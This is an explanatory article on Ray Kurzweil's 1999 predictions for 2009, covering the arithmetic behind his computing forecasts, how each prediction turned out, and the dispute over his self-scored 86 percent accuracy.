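# Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and how they were scored

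## What is the 2009 chapter, and how were its predictions made?

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a 1999 book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil about computers that come to match and then exceed human intelligence. It describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Chapter 9 covers 2009 and is written in the present tense. Kurzweil (2010) scored the chapter at 86 percent correct in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Outside graders have scored the same or similar claims much lower.

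Kurzweil became known for machines that recognize patterns. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recounts writing software that could read print in any typeface, then sitting on a plane next to a blind man who told him that ordinary printed material was the one thing he had trouble with. That conversation led to the print-to-speech reading machine. Speech recognition and music synthesizers followed. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting to time these projects, because most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. Reading machines, dictation software and electronic instruments, all from his own fields, appear throughout the 2009 chapter.

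Kurzweil says he wrote the book in the mid to late 1990s. One of the chapter's endnotes cites a newspaper article from May 1998, so he was still working on it then, about eleven years before 2009.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based the numerical forecasts on a thesis he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this thesis, the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially, and the growth itself speeds up. Price-performance is how much computing a fixed sum of money buys.

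Kurzweil gives his reasoning in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Engineers use the latest tools to build the next ones, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people put more money into improving it, which also raises the growth rate. Any one technique eventually reaches its limit. In the 1950s, engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep the vacuum, so they moved to transistors. Kurzweil counts five such techniques in computing since the 1890 US census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits.

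As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls these machines famous, and choosing different ones would presumably change the doubling times somewhat.

Not everyone accepted the law of accelerating returns as a law. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described it as Kurzweil's own invention and called the book an extended reflection on the implications of Moore's law. The disagreement makes little difference to a forecast of 2009. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to last until about 2019, so he needed only the existing rate of improvement to continue, without a successor technology. He put that rate at one doubling a year, reasoning that chips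 doubled both their transistor count and their speed every 24 months, a fourfold gain.

From there a forecast is simple arithmetic. Take the present value, choose a doubling time, and count how many doublings fit into the interval:

future value = present value × 2^(years ÷ doubling time)

### A trillion calculations per second for $1,000

In the 2009 chapter, a personal computer costing $1,000 in 1999 dollars performs about a trillion calculations per second. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024), so a machine that managed a billion calculations per second in 1999 would get there in a decade at one doubling a year. An ordinary computer of the time was well short of a billion. Kurzweil's working is in an endnote, which the blogger Rad Geek (2009), in *Claim Chowder*, reprinted along with the chapter. It contains two projections:

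- Ordinary personal computers: a 1998 machine ran about 150 million instructions per second for $1,000. Eleven yearly doublings multiply this by 2,048, giving about 300 billion instructions per second in 2009. An instruction does less work than a calculation, so Kurzweil cuts the figure to around 100 billion calculations.
- Neural computers, meaning hardware for running artificial neural networks: a 1997 machine did about 2 billion "neural connection calculations" per second for $2,000, or 1 billion per $1,000. Twelve doublings multiply this by 4,096, giving about 4 trillion.

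Kurzweil then supposes that by 2009 computers will routinely do both kinds of work. If a quarter of the work is neural, the weighted average is 0.25 × 4 trillion plus 0.75 × 100 billion, or slightly over a trillion, almost all of it from the neural quarter. The speed of an ordinary 1998 computer would have had to double nearly 13 times in eleven years to reach a trillion, even if every instruction counted as a full calculation.

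The answer also depends heavily on the doubling time. If speed doubles every eighteen months, 150 million instructions per second grows to about 24 billion by 2009, less than a tenth of Kurzweil's 300 billion.

Whether the forecast came true depends on the chip. Kurzweil says the main processors in 2009 business computers, which had two or four cores, got most of their power from serial computation at "over two billion operations per second". Even if each core completes several arithmetic operations per clock cycle, a four-core chip performs only tens of billions of operations per second. That is somewhat below the 100 billion (a tenth of a trillion) that Kurzweil projected for ordinary computing.

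Graphics chips do far better, because they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Kurzweil relies on them to argue that the forecast was correct. He lists an Nvidia GTX 280 card at 0.9 trillion floating-point operations per second for about $500, and an ATI 4870X2 at 2 trillion for the same price, with roughly $400 to $500 more for the rest of the computer. The prices are his own estimates, and the cards' speeds are peaks, which a program reaches only if it can keep the whole chip busy. Still, a person could buy the machine he describes. His 2010 restatement of the prediction also omits the words "in 1999 dollars", which makes the test a little harder, since $1,000 bought more in 1999 than it did ten years later.

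So the forecast holds if a graphics card counts, but is off by a factor of more than ten if only the main processor does. The chapter's wording doesn't resolve this, because "calculations per second" is not a standard unit. The endnote alone uses instructions, calculations and neural connection calculations, and Kurzweil's 2010 defence switches to floating-point operations, which are sums and products of numbers with decimal places. Counting the graphics card seems fair because he had predicted that highly parallel computation would supply most of the total, although he expected it to come from neural computers rather than video game hardware.

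### Supercomputers with the capacity of a brain

Kurzweil also predicted that supercomputers in 2009 would at least match the hardware capacity of the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second, or 20 petaflops. A petaflop is a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations per second. He derived the supercomputer forecast from his forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second. He multiplied that by 20,000 because the most powerful supercomputers were 20,000 times as powerful as a $1,000 machine.

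This forecast is easier to check, since the TOP500 project publishes a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. It ranks them by their measured speed on Linpack, a standard test, and also lists their theoretical peak speeds. In TOP500's *November 2009* (2009), Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ranked first but fell short of the forecast by a factor of about eleven on measured speed and nearly nine on peak speed. On the June 2012 list (TOP500, 2012), IBM's Sequoia had a peak speed just over the forecast 20 petaflops, but its measured speed was below that. The Chinese machine Tianhe-2 passed 20 petaflops on measured speed a year later, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013), and it was still the only machine to have done so in TOP500's *TOP 10 Sites for June 2014* (2014).

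| List | Fastest machine | Measured speed (petaflops) | Theoretical peak (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Jaguar | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| June 2012 | Sequoia | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 54.9 |

The prediction was therefore wrong for 2009 and came true two and a half to three and a half years late, a delay that Kurzweil does not regard as a real miss. The error was in the forecast's level rather than its rate of growth. Between November 2009 and June 2013 the top measured speed rose about nineteenfold, slightly more than one doubling a year. The endnotes show that the excess came from the neural connection calculations, which raised the forecasts to a trillion calculations per second for the $1,000 computer and 20 petaflops for the supercomputer. If Kurzweil had instead multiplied his projection for ordinary computing, 100 billion calculations per second, by the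 same 20,000, he would have forecast 2 petaflops, very close to Jaguar's speed. Cheap graphics cards made up the difference for the $1,000 computer, but supercomputers had no equivalent.

Kurzweil also predicted that people would combine unused computers on the Internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of the brain. The largest example he cites is Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates protein folding on thousands of linked computers. He gives its speed as 3.9 petaflops, more than twice Jaguar's but about a fifth of his figure for the brain.

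The book's figure for the brain's speed is only an estimate. In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil gave 10 million billion calculations per second as a conservative number for simulating a brain, half of what he had used in the book. The TOP500 lists record only how fast computers were, so they can't be used to check either number.

### How the chapter is written

These computing forecasts take up three sentences in a chapter of about a dozen pages. Its ten headings are the computer itself, education, disabilities, communication, business and economics, politics and society, the arts, warfare, health and medicine, and philosophy. Elsewhere in the chapter, Kurzweil predicts that at least half of all transactions will take place online, that the average household will have more than a hundred computers, and that a student's tablet will weigh under a pound, but he shows no calculation for any of these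 numbers. Of the chapter's six endnotes, only the two on computing speed contain a projection from a growth curve.

The other four point to things already in development. Two support the claim that cables are disappearing by citing Bluetooth, a short-range wireless standard that eighteen manufacturers planned to introduce in late 1999. Another is about Microvision, a Seattle company that was selling the military an expensive display that projects images onto a pilot's retina. Its chief executive expected a consumer version before 2000. The last is about cancer drugs that had worked remarkably well in mice. Here Kurzweil uses a different method, taking a prototype or an announcement and supposing that a decade is enough for it to become an everyday product.

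Most of the chapter consists of claims about what people do. A typical one concerns continuous speech recognition, software that turns naturally flowing speech into text without pauses between words:

> The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition (CSR) dictation software

Exponential growth in computing makes it likely that a cheap computer of 2009 will be fast enough to run good dictation software. It does not show that anyone will have written software accurate enough, or that people in a shared office will want to talk to their computers when they could type. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2010 that price-performance and capacity are predictable, but which project, company or technical standard will win in the market is not. The blogger Rad Geek makes a similar point about travel bookings. Kurzweil predicted that people would make reservations by talking to a simulated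 person on a screen. By 2009 many people did book their travel online, but they used plain websites, and Rad Geek doubts that they would have wanted the animated agent even if someone had built it.

Many of these claims are vaguely worded. Kurzweil writes that three-dimensional chips are "commonly used", that computers "routinely" include video cameras, and that language user interfaces, his name for programs that people operate by talking to them in ordinary language, are "ubiquitous". He gives no percentages, so a reader could take "commonly" to mean one chip in twenty or most of them. He also gives no probabilities. He states in the same flat present tense that researchers have begun to reverse-engineer the brain and that drivers on intelligent highways can sit back and relax, although he can hardly have been equally sure of both.

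Kurzweil also hedges, saying that virtual reality is at an early stage, household robots are "not yet fully accepted", and keyboards are still in use. Some of these hedges are themselves quite safe predictions. The sentence about dictation ends by noting that people still use keyboards, which makes it a compound prediction, one that joins several claims. A grader can mark the bold claim and the easy one separately, or mark the sentence as a whole and decide whether the false part makes all of it false. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), complains that Kurzweil does this repeatedly. Kurzweil predicts lighter and thinner portable computers, which nobody would dispute, and in the next sentence predicts that computers will commonly be embedded in rings and earrings.

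The chapter closes with a dialogue between Kurzweil, who is still in 1999, and Molly, an invented interviewer who lives in 2009. He asks her how his predictions have turned out. She says not very well and complains that the translating telephones are "constantly screwing up", although she relies on one to talk to her fiancé's father in Belgium. In the main text, Kurzweil wrote only that such telephones are in common use for many pairs of languages. *'Human' machines*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, attributes a stronger claim to him, that the translating telephone would be perfected within ten years.

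On cancer, by contrast, the dialogue claims more than the main text, which predicts that bioengineered treatments will reduce the disease's toll. Molly tells the author that this was an understatement, because new drugs have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he had not been willing to predict that much. Rennie calls this having it both ways. Anyone grading the chapter has to decide whether Molly's remarks count as predictions, which is one of several reasons why people count different numbers of predictions.

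## Which predictions had come true by the end of 2009?

A minority of Kurzweil's claims had clearly come true by the end of 2009, and many of the others came true over the next ten years. For the vaguer claims, the result sometimes depends on which measure is used. Most of the good statistics are American, which suits a chapter mainly about American life.

### Personal computers

Kurzweil's first prediction was that "individuals primarily use portable computers". In the United States this was nearly true. According to Pew Research Center's *Laptop Computers Now Roughly as Popular as Desktops* (2011), 59 percent of adults owned a desktop in 2010 and 52 percent owned a laptop, up from about a third in 2006. Among millennials, the youngest adults in the survey, 70 percent had a laptop and 57 percent a desktop. These figures measure ownership rather than primary use, but at worst the prediction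 was a year or two late. If mobile phones count, it was comfortably right, since Pew found that 85 percent of adults had a cell phone in 2010. Kurzweil did include phone-like devices among his personal computers.

He also expected computers to "routinely include wireless technology", and they did. Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of American adults went online wirelessly, by laptop or phone, in 2009, and 59 percent did a year later. But the network was not yet "ever-present" or "very-high-bandwidth". Third-generation phone networks handled email and web pages adequately but films poorly, and American carriers were only starting to build faster ones.

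The prediction "Cables are disappearing" did less well. Wi-Fi had replaced the network cable in many homes, and many people used Bluetooth phone headsets. But Kurzweil's list of devices included pointing devices, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard. Most of these still used cables in 2009, and displays almost always did. Headphones and home printers have since largely gone wireless, but most desktop monitors still need a cable in 2026.

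Kurzweil predicted that hard drives and other rotating memories would be "on their way out", except in servers, and that most personal computers would have no moving parts. This was true of phones and small music players, which used flash memory, but nearly all laptops still had a hard disk because solid-state drives cost many times more per gigabyte. Solid-state drives became normal in new laptops in the second half of the 2010s, so he was right about the trend but up to ten years early. He was also right to make an exception for servers, since data centers still keep huge amounts of data on spinning disks.

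Kurzweil wrongly expected most users to keep their files on a server at home, because they would want private information "under their own physical control". Instead, they left their email and photographs with companies such as Google and Facebook, and later moved much of the rest to online storage.

Kurzweil predicted that most purchases of books, music, videos and games would "not involve any physical object", which was false for 2009. Music came closest, with downloads and other digital formats bringing in about 40 percent of American recorded-music revenue that year and passing half around 2011. Films still sold mainly on disc, and e-books made up only about 3 percent of trade book sales. Streaming and downloads took over video and games during the following decade, but printed books still outsell e-books in 2026.

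### Dictation and talking computers

Kurzweil's prediction that people would dictate most of their text was clearly wrong, though no statistical agency counts how people produce text. In 2009 dictation software was mainly a tool for doctors, lawyers and people who found typing painful. In 2026 most people still type most of what they write, even though any smartphone can take dictation.

Kurzweil also predicted that speech recognition would be "very accurate, far more so than the human transcriptionists" it had replaced. This is easier to check, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked with speech researchers since the mid-1980s to test their systems. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A perfect transcript scores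 zero, and a very bad one can score above 100 percent because inserted words count as errors.

Kurzweil's prediction was a reasonable extrapolation from the quick progress in speech recognition when he was writing. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported an error rate of 13.5 percent for the best system, down from 16.2 percent a year earlier. If errors had kept falling by a sixth every year, the rate would have been just under 2 percent in 2009. Human transcribers get about 2 to 4 percent of words wrong, according to a chart in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* (Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo).

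Errors did not keep falling at that rate. In 2002, when the best systems still made nearly six times as many errors as people did when transcribing broadcast news, researchers also began testing systems on recordings of meetings. Fiscus and colleagues show little progress on meetings. When each speaker in a conference meeting wore a headset, the lowest error rate was 25.9 percent in 2005, 24.2 percent in 2006 and 25.7 percent in 2007. With microphones on the table, the best system in 2007 had an error rate of 40.6 percent.

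NIST's next evaluation, in April 2009, is the best evidence for that year. In *The AMIDA 2009 Meeting Transcription System*, Hain, Burget and colleagues reported word error rates of 27.4 percent with headsets and 33.2 percent with distant microphones. The second figure was the best of any team's for distant microphones. The recordings changed between evaluations, so small differences from year to year mean little. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists no later evaluation in the series.

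A single speaker talking clearly to a program that had adapted to their voice got much better results than these figures. In a meeting, people interrupt each other, and one person's microphone picks up another's voice. The prediction was still false, because Kurzweil set the bar at professional transcribers, and no system had reached it on broadcasts, telephone calls or meetings.

Speech recognition software matched professional transcribers on telephone calls about seven years later. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) at Microsoft first measured how well people do. They added NIST's test recordings, without comment, to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed and another corrected. The professionals got 5.9 percent of words wrong in conversations between strangers and 11.3 percent in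 calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system got 5.8 and 11.0 percent wrong.

How impressive that is depends on which human transcribers the system is compared with. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier human error rates, measured on a different set of recordings, of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for extremely careful transcription and 9.6 percent for quick transcription. IBM researchers hired their own transcribers and used a more careful procedure, which gave a human error rate of 5.1 percent on calls between strangers. They concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that no machine had yet matched people even on these calls, and they called parity on calls between friends and relatives "a distant dream". Microsoft announced later in 2017 that its system had reached 5.1 percent on the strangers' calls too.

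*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that all these comparisons are circular, because conversation has no script and human transcribers also write the "correct" transcript. Even so, speech recognition seems to have roughly matched people by 2016 or 2017, at least on the easier calls. It was "far more" accurate only when compared with people working fast.

Kurzweil predicted that language user interfaces would be "ubiquitous" by 2009, handling routine purchases and inquiries, often through an animated character. Airlines and banks had telephone systems that understood a spoken city or account number. These were as narrow as he had expected, but they were not very "responsive and precise" and had no animated characters. Some animated characters existed elsewhere, such as Anna on IKEA's website, who answered typed questions. The prediction was partly right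 about telephone systems but otherwise almost entirely wrong.

Apple put its assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa on a home speaker in 2014. Kurzweil had guessed that users would prefer female assistants, and both products launched in the United States with a woman's voice. They worked best on short, simple requests. Chatbots built on large language models, beginning with ChatGPT in late 2022, could handle longer, more complex ones. As of 2026, people can talk to these chatbots aloud about almost anything, which goes well beyond the narrow assistants in Kurzweil's chapter on 2009, though most still have no animated body.

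### Screens, faces and virtual reality

Kurzweil predicted that people would do most of their reading on displays. Roger Bohn and James Short of the University of California, San Diego, estimated that in 2008 Americans got about 27 percent of the words they took in from computers and only 9 percent from print, with television and radio supplying most of the rest. Not all the words from computers were written, but on that estimate the prediction had probably come true, through email and web pages. Kurzweil had also expected people to read books, magazines and newspapers routinely on screens the size of "small books", but in 2009, two years after Amazon released its Kindle reader, only a small minority did.

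Kurzweil predicted that computers would "reliably identify their owners from their faces". By 2009, several manufacturers were selling laptops that logged people in this way, but the recognition was unreliable. In February of that year, Vietnamese security researchers showed that they could log in with a photograph of the owner. Face recognition became a dependable way to unlock ordinary devices between 2015, when Microsoft introduced Windows Hello, and 2017, when Apple introduced Face ID.

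The chapter describes the sights and sounds of virtual reality in 2009 as "compelling". No widely sold headset offered that in 2009, and the first good consumer ones, the Oculus Rift and HTC Vive, went on sale in 2016. Today's headsets are convincing, but far fewer people use them than ordinary screens. Kurzweil also expected realistic virtual meeting places to replace online chat rooms, but chat rooms were replaced mostly by social networks such as Facebook.

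Kurzweil did better on touch, largely because he predicted less. He expected force-feedback devices to be "widely used in games", and most game controllers did vibrate in 2009, as some already had in 1997. Surgeons could also train on simulators that pushed back against their instruments. But he meant devices that let people feel objects and other people at a distance, and these hardly exist outside laboratories even in 2026.

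### Schools and the economy

In the 2009 chapter, Kurzweil predicted that every student would have a thin tablet weighing under a pound and would operate it "primarily by voice" and with a pencil-like pointer. A US Department of Education survey found about five students for every computer available in American public-school classrooms in 2009. Apple released the iPad the following spring, at a pound and a half, and lighter tablets and good styluses followed. By the early 2020s, roughly ten years later than Kurzweil predicted, most American schools were giving each student a device, but it was usually a cheap laptop that students operated by typing.

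Kurzweil also correctly predicted that distance learning would be "commonplace." About a fifth of American undergraduates took at least one distance course in the 2007–08 academic year.

Kurzweil's economic forecasts were inaccurate. He described ten years of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", interrupted only by occasional corrections. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, counts two in that time. One ran from March to November 2001 and the other from December 2007 to June 2009, the longest since the 1930s. Kurzweil expected the greatest gains to be in the stock market, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed 1999 at 1,469 and 2009 at 1,115, a fall of 24 percent before dividends. The expansions and higher share prices that came later don't make the forecasts correct, because they were about those ten years.

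Kurzweil was half right about deflation. He predicted that falling prices would worry economists in the early 2000s, until they realized that deflation was a good thing. Economists did worry about deflation in 2002 and 2003, but they did not come to see it as good. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to 1 percent partly to prevent it.

The prediction that "at least half of all transactions are conducted online" was far too high for retail sales. According to the Census Bureau, about 4 percent of American retail sales were online in 2009, and only about 16 percent were by 2024. Trade between businesses came much closer to half. The bureau classed roughly two fifths of manufacturers' shipments in 2009 as electronic commerce, but that figure includes orders sent through private networks, some of which were older than the web.

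Kurzweil predicted that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon line" would pass a trillion dollars in market value. He didn't name the company, but Microsoft, near Seattle, is the obvious candidate. It was worth around $600 billion at the end of 1999 and less than half of that ten years later. Apple became the first American company to reach a trillion dollars, in August 2018, but its California headquarters are too far south. Amazon, in Seattle, briefly reached a trillion a month later, and Microsoft passed it in 2019, so the prediction came true nine or ten years late.

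### Intelligent roads

Kurzweil predicted that on long-distance highways, drivers would let the car lock onto sensors in the road and "sit back and relax". A consortium backed by the US government had tested the idea in August 1997, when it ran automated cars on a highway in San Diego, some of them steering by magnets set into the surface. The government then dropped the program, and no country had such highways in ordinary use in 2009.

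No highway guided cars in 2009, and none does in 2026. Self-driving taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they navigate with onboard cameras, radar, lasers and maps, so the roads didn't have to be rebuilt. Kurzweil was right that cars would drive themselves, but he predicted it much too early and expected the intelligence to be in the roads rather than the cars.

### Medicine

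Kurzweil predicted that telemedicine would be "widely used", with doctors examining patients from a distance by sight, sound and touch. In 2009 it mostly connected specialists with rural clinics, prisons and military or veterans' hospitals. It became common only when the COVID-19 pandemic closed doctors' offices. Medicare, the American insurance program for older people, paid for under a million remote visits in 2019 and more than 50 million in 2020. These visits were conversations by video or telephone, and remote examination by touch is still rare.

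As Kurzweil predicted, computers "routinely" helped to interpret some medical images by 2009. In 2008 radiologists were using detection software on about three quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare paid for. The benefit to patients was less clear, since Joshua Fenton and colleagues found in 2007 that clinics that adopted the software sent more women for biopsies without clearly finding more cancers. Kurzweil's broader claim, that diagnosis "almost always" involves an expert system, was false in 2009. Doctors use AI much more now, but "almost always" is still too strong.

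The last health prediction was that bioengineered treatments would have "reduced the toll" from cancer and heart disease. This is true as Kurzweil wrote it, but the toll fell mostly for other reasons. Between 1999 and 2009 the American death rate, adjusted for age, dropped by about 14 percent for cancer and about 30 percent for heart disease. Fewer people smoked, screening caught some cancers earlier, and ordinary pills controlled more people's cholesterol and blood pressure. Bioengineered drugs helped in particular diseases, such as Herceptin in some breast cancers. Avastin, which doctors could prescribe from 2004, cuts off a tumor's blood supply, much like the drugs that Molly says have nearly ended cancer, but it typically delays the disease by months.

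### Do the hits cluster?

Around 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and AI), thought that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and had generally done much better on software. The comment was mainly about his predictions for 2019, but the commenter recalled having the same impression of the earlier set.

By the end of 2009, Kurzweil's hardware predictions had generally done better than his software predictions. The most accurate include laptops and built-in wireless, and supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's computing power only a few years late. His predictions about speech software came true at least seven years late, if at all, and reliable face recognition was late by a similar amount.

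The commenter has a stronger case if "hardware" means the shape of gadgets rather than their power. Kurzweil expected computers in rings and earrings, lasers in eyeglasses and sensors in the roads, but people mostly got thinner laptops and better phones. The software predictions also look much more accurate with a long grace period after the stated date. Much of that improvement came from neural networks, which learn from examples and need a lot of computing power. As the commenter says, nobody could have foreseen this by extrapolating from the speech recognition methods of 1999.

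The main text makes too few claims about biology to judge Kurzweil's predictions in that field, though death rates did move the way he said. Only Molly's remark about cancer is a serious overestimate.

Predictions tended to come true when they described something many people were already doing in 1999. Laptops, distance courses and vibrating game controllers were already on the market and only had to remain in use or spread. Dictating instead of typing, or shopping with the help of an animated character, meant giving up something that already worked, and most people didn't switch. But existing trends did not always continue. The rising stock market was one of the most visible trends of 1999, and Kurzweil's confidence in it led to one of his clearest misses.

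## How did Kurzweil arrive at 86 percent, and what did critics answer?

Critics began checking the chapter's predictions before 2009. A member of the Immortality Institute's online forum about life extension compiled a list of about thirty predictions, a small part of the chapter. In December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, reposted the list in *Disappointment in the Future*, commenting that it was "not looking good".

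Yudkowsky objected to the amount of detail in Kurzweil's predictions, but warned readers not to conclude that technology moves slowly. Each detail a forecaster adds, such as a laser in the eyeglasses or a computer in an earring, is one more thing that has to come true, so a vivid forecast is less likely to be right than a plain one.

His readers began scoring the predictions in the comments. One found 9 of 31 right on a generous reading and 2 on a strict one. Another thought about a sixth had come true and another sixth would follow within five to eight years. A third gave Kurzweil 6 out of 7 for purely technical predictions, but only 5 out of 24 for those that depended on what people would buy and use. The same reader, or another with a similar view, said it was too early to judge because exponential growth would bring much of the progress in the last year.

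In January 2010, Michael Anissimov used his blog, Accelerating Future, to list seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Anissimov admired Kurzweil but thought that futurists should answer for their forecasts, and that Kurzweil would benefit from admitting some mistakes. Kurzweil replied on January 17 in a letter that John Rennie quotes from in IEEE Spectrum. Kurzweil objected to being judged on seven predictions when he had made 108, and he promised to analyze every one.

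### From 108 predictions to 147

The letter gave only totals. The full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, is dated October 2010, but Kurzweil quotes a December 16 stock index in it, so he was still revising it then. His count had changed by that time.

| Kurzweil's mark | Letter, January 2010 | Essay, October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
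| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off, or wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Correct or essentially correct | 102 (94 percent) | 127 (86 percent) |

Kurzweil labeled twelve predictions "essentially correct," meaning that they were not yet true at the end of 2009 but he expected them to come true within a few years. Without them, his score is 115 out of 147, or 78 percent.

Kurzweil doesn't explain where the other 39 predictions came from. He probably split the text into smaller pieces, since some of the 147 are only parts of sentences. "Virtually all communication is digital and encrypted" is one prediction, and the rest of the sentence, "with keys available to government authorities", is another. The new count did not favor him overall, since it has 14 more predictions in the "partially correct" group, which don't count toward the 86 percent.

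Kurzweil calls three predictions wrong: that people create most text by speaking, that intelligent roads are in use, and that a company in the northwestern United States is worth a trillion dollars. He says the last one referred to Microsoft and was somewhat tongue-in-cheek. He notes that PetroChina had briefly passed a trillion dollars in 2007 and that Beijing is, in a sense, west of the Mississippi, but he still counts the prediction as wrong.

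Dividing the chapter this way also counts some claims more than once. Dictation gets three different marks in three sections. Kurzweil marks the prediction that most text is dictated "partially correct" in the section on computers and "wrong" in the section on education. In the section on the arts, he marks the weaker claim that writers use voice-activated word processing "correct". He also gives himself three correct marks for saying, in different words, that virtual reality still lacks a good sense of touch.

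Kurzweil's most surprising mark is for "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", which he calls correct despite two recessions in that period. He relies on the chapter's qualifier, "despite occasional corrections", and on annual figures. Inflation-adjusted American output grew every year from 1999 except 2009 and ended about 20 percent higher. The 2001 recession does not show up in the annual figures because output for the whole year was still slightly higher than in 2000. Output per person rose just under 10 percent over the ten years, or less than 1 percent a year, which is weak by American standards.

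Several other predictions that Kurzweil marks "correct" don't fit well with his own evidence. He predicted that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, and marks this correct while acknowledging that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer video calls. His evidence includes Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010. He also predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. For this he cites an estimate of about 30 per home, adds about three dozen for a car, and calls the prediction essentially correct.

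### The cases Kurzweil defended

Kurzweil answered his critics at length on a handful of predictions. Most of these disputes turn on what an ordinary word means.

**Computers in clothing and jewelry.** Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marks this correct. His examples include music players clipped to shirts, health monitors woven into underwear, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also cites an estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009. But a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing, and computers in rings and earrings were curiosities. Smartwatches became common later. The Apple Watch went on sale in 2015, and in 2019 Pew Research Center found that about one in five American adults regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker.

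**A dozen computers on the body.** Kurzweil calls this prediction essentially correct. He imagines someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a laptop and a printer, and notes that many of these devices contain more than one computer. He also counts each core of a multi-core chip as a computer, so a single modern phone provides more than half the dozen. Rennie was willing to count anything with a microprocessor, but doubted that many people carried a dozen such devices, or that many of the devices were networked with each other, as the chapter predicts.

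**Portable computers without keyboards.** Kurzweil counts phones, cameras, music players and handheld games as portable computers, and most of these devices had no alphabetic keyboard in 2009. He adds that every portable computer had one when he made the prediction, which is true only if "portable computer" means a laptop. Nintendo had already sold tens of millions of Game Boys, and the PalmPilot, a pocket organizer operated with a stylus, had been on sale since 1996. The prediction was therefore already true when he wrote it if the term includes such devices, and false in 2009 if it means only laptops, nearly all of which had keyboards.

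Kurzweil has the stronger argument about displays in eyeglasses. In the chapter he wrote only that such displays "are also used", and he points out that this doesn't mean most displays are of this kind, or even that they are common. American soldiers were using Microvision's retinal displays, and Japanese companies were developing others. Under that reading, though, he predicted very little, since Microvision was already selling displays to the military when he wrote the book.

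**Three-dimensional chips.** In his letter to Anissimov, Kurzweil wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were now three-dimensional. In the essay, he claimed this only of most chips made for image sensors and for tiny mechanical devices such as motion sensors. Rennie answered that stacked chips were a niche product. He cited a 2008 market survey projecting that by 2015 they would make up about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest. Kurzweil quoted a forecast of 6 percent by 2015 for chips joined by vertical connections through the silicon. It is hard to see how a technology expected to reach that share by 2015 could be "commonly used" in 2009. Stacking did take over in flash memory during the later 2010s, after Samsung began mass production in 2013.

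The chapter says that people commonly use translating telephones "for many language pairs". Kurzweil relies mainly on Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between English and Spanish when it came out in October 2009. Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic versions followed in 2010, and the app reached number one among iPhone apps in Japan within days of its launch there. This shows that the technology existed and that people wanted it, but one language pair, on sale for the last few months of 2009, is far from common use of many. Kurzweil seems to have been unsure, because he marks the telephones "essentially correct" in one section and a very similar claim about translating "listening machines" as "correct" in another.

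Kurzweil marks "Warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices" as correct. The growth he describes was real. The American military had 167 drones in 2001 and about 5,500 by 2009, when its Predators and Reapers were flying 34 surveillance patrols a day over Iraq and Afghanistan. In Pakistan, drones carried out nearly all of the American campaign. But most of the 5,500 were small observation aircraft. In Afghanistan, crewed planes still dropped most of the bombs, and tens of thousands of American soldiers were fighting on the ground. The prediction fits the war in Ukraine much better, where, by most estimates, drones were causing most of the casualties on both sides by 2025. But Kurzweil also predicted that humans would be "generally far removed from the scene of battle", and soldiers in Ukraine are still in the trenches.

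### Selection and lateness

Kurzweil's first general argument is that critics pick out the misses. He complains that one commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil counts as correct or essentially correct. This is a fair objection to anyone who estimates his accuracy from a handful of examples. Counting all seven of the disputed predictions above as wrong would lower his score only from 86 to 82 percent. But the objection does not show that the seven were correct, and Anissimov had claimed only that they looked wrong.

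Kurzweil's second argument is that if a prediction comes true slightly late, his view of the future was still right. He says he made his predictions by decade rather than by year. He also says skeptics respond to his predictions by claiming they will take many decades or centuries, or will never happen, rather than that they will come true a few years late.

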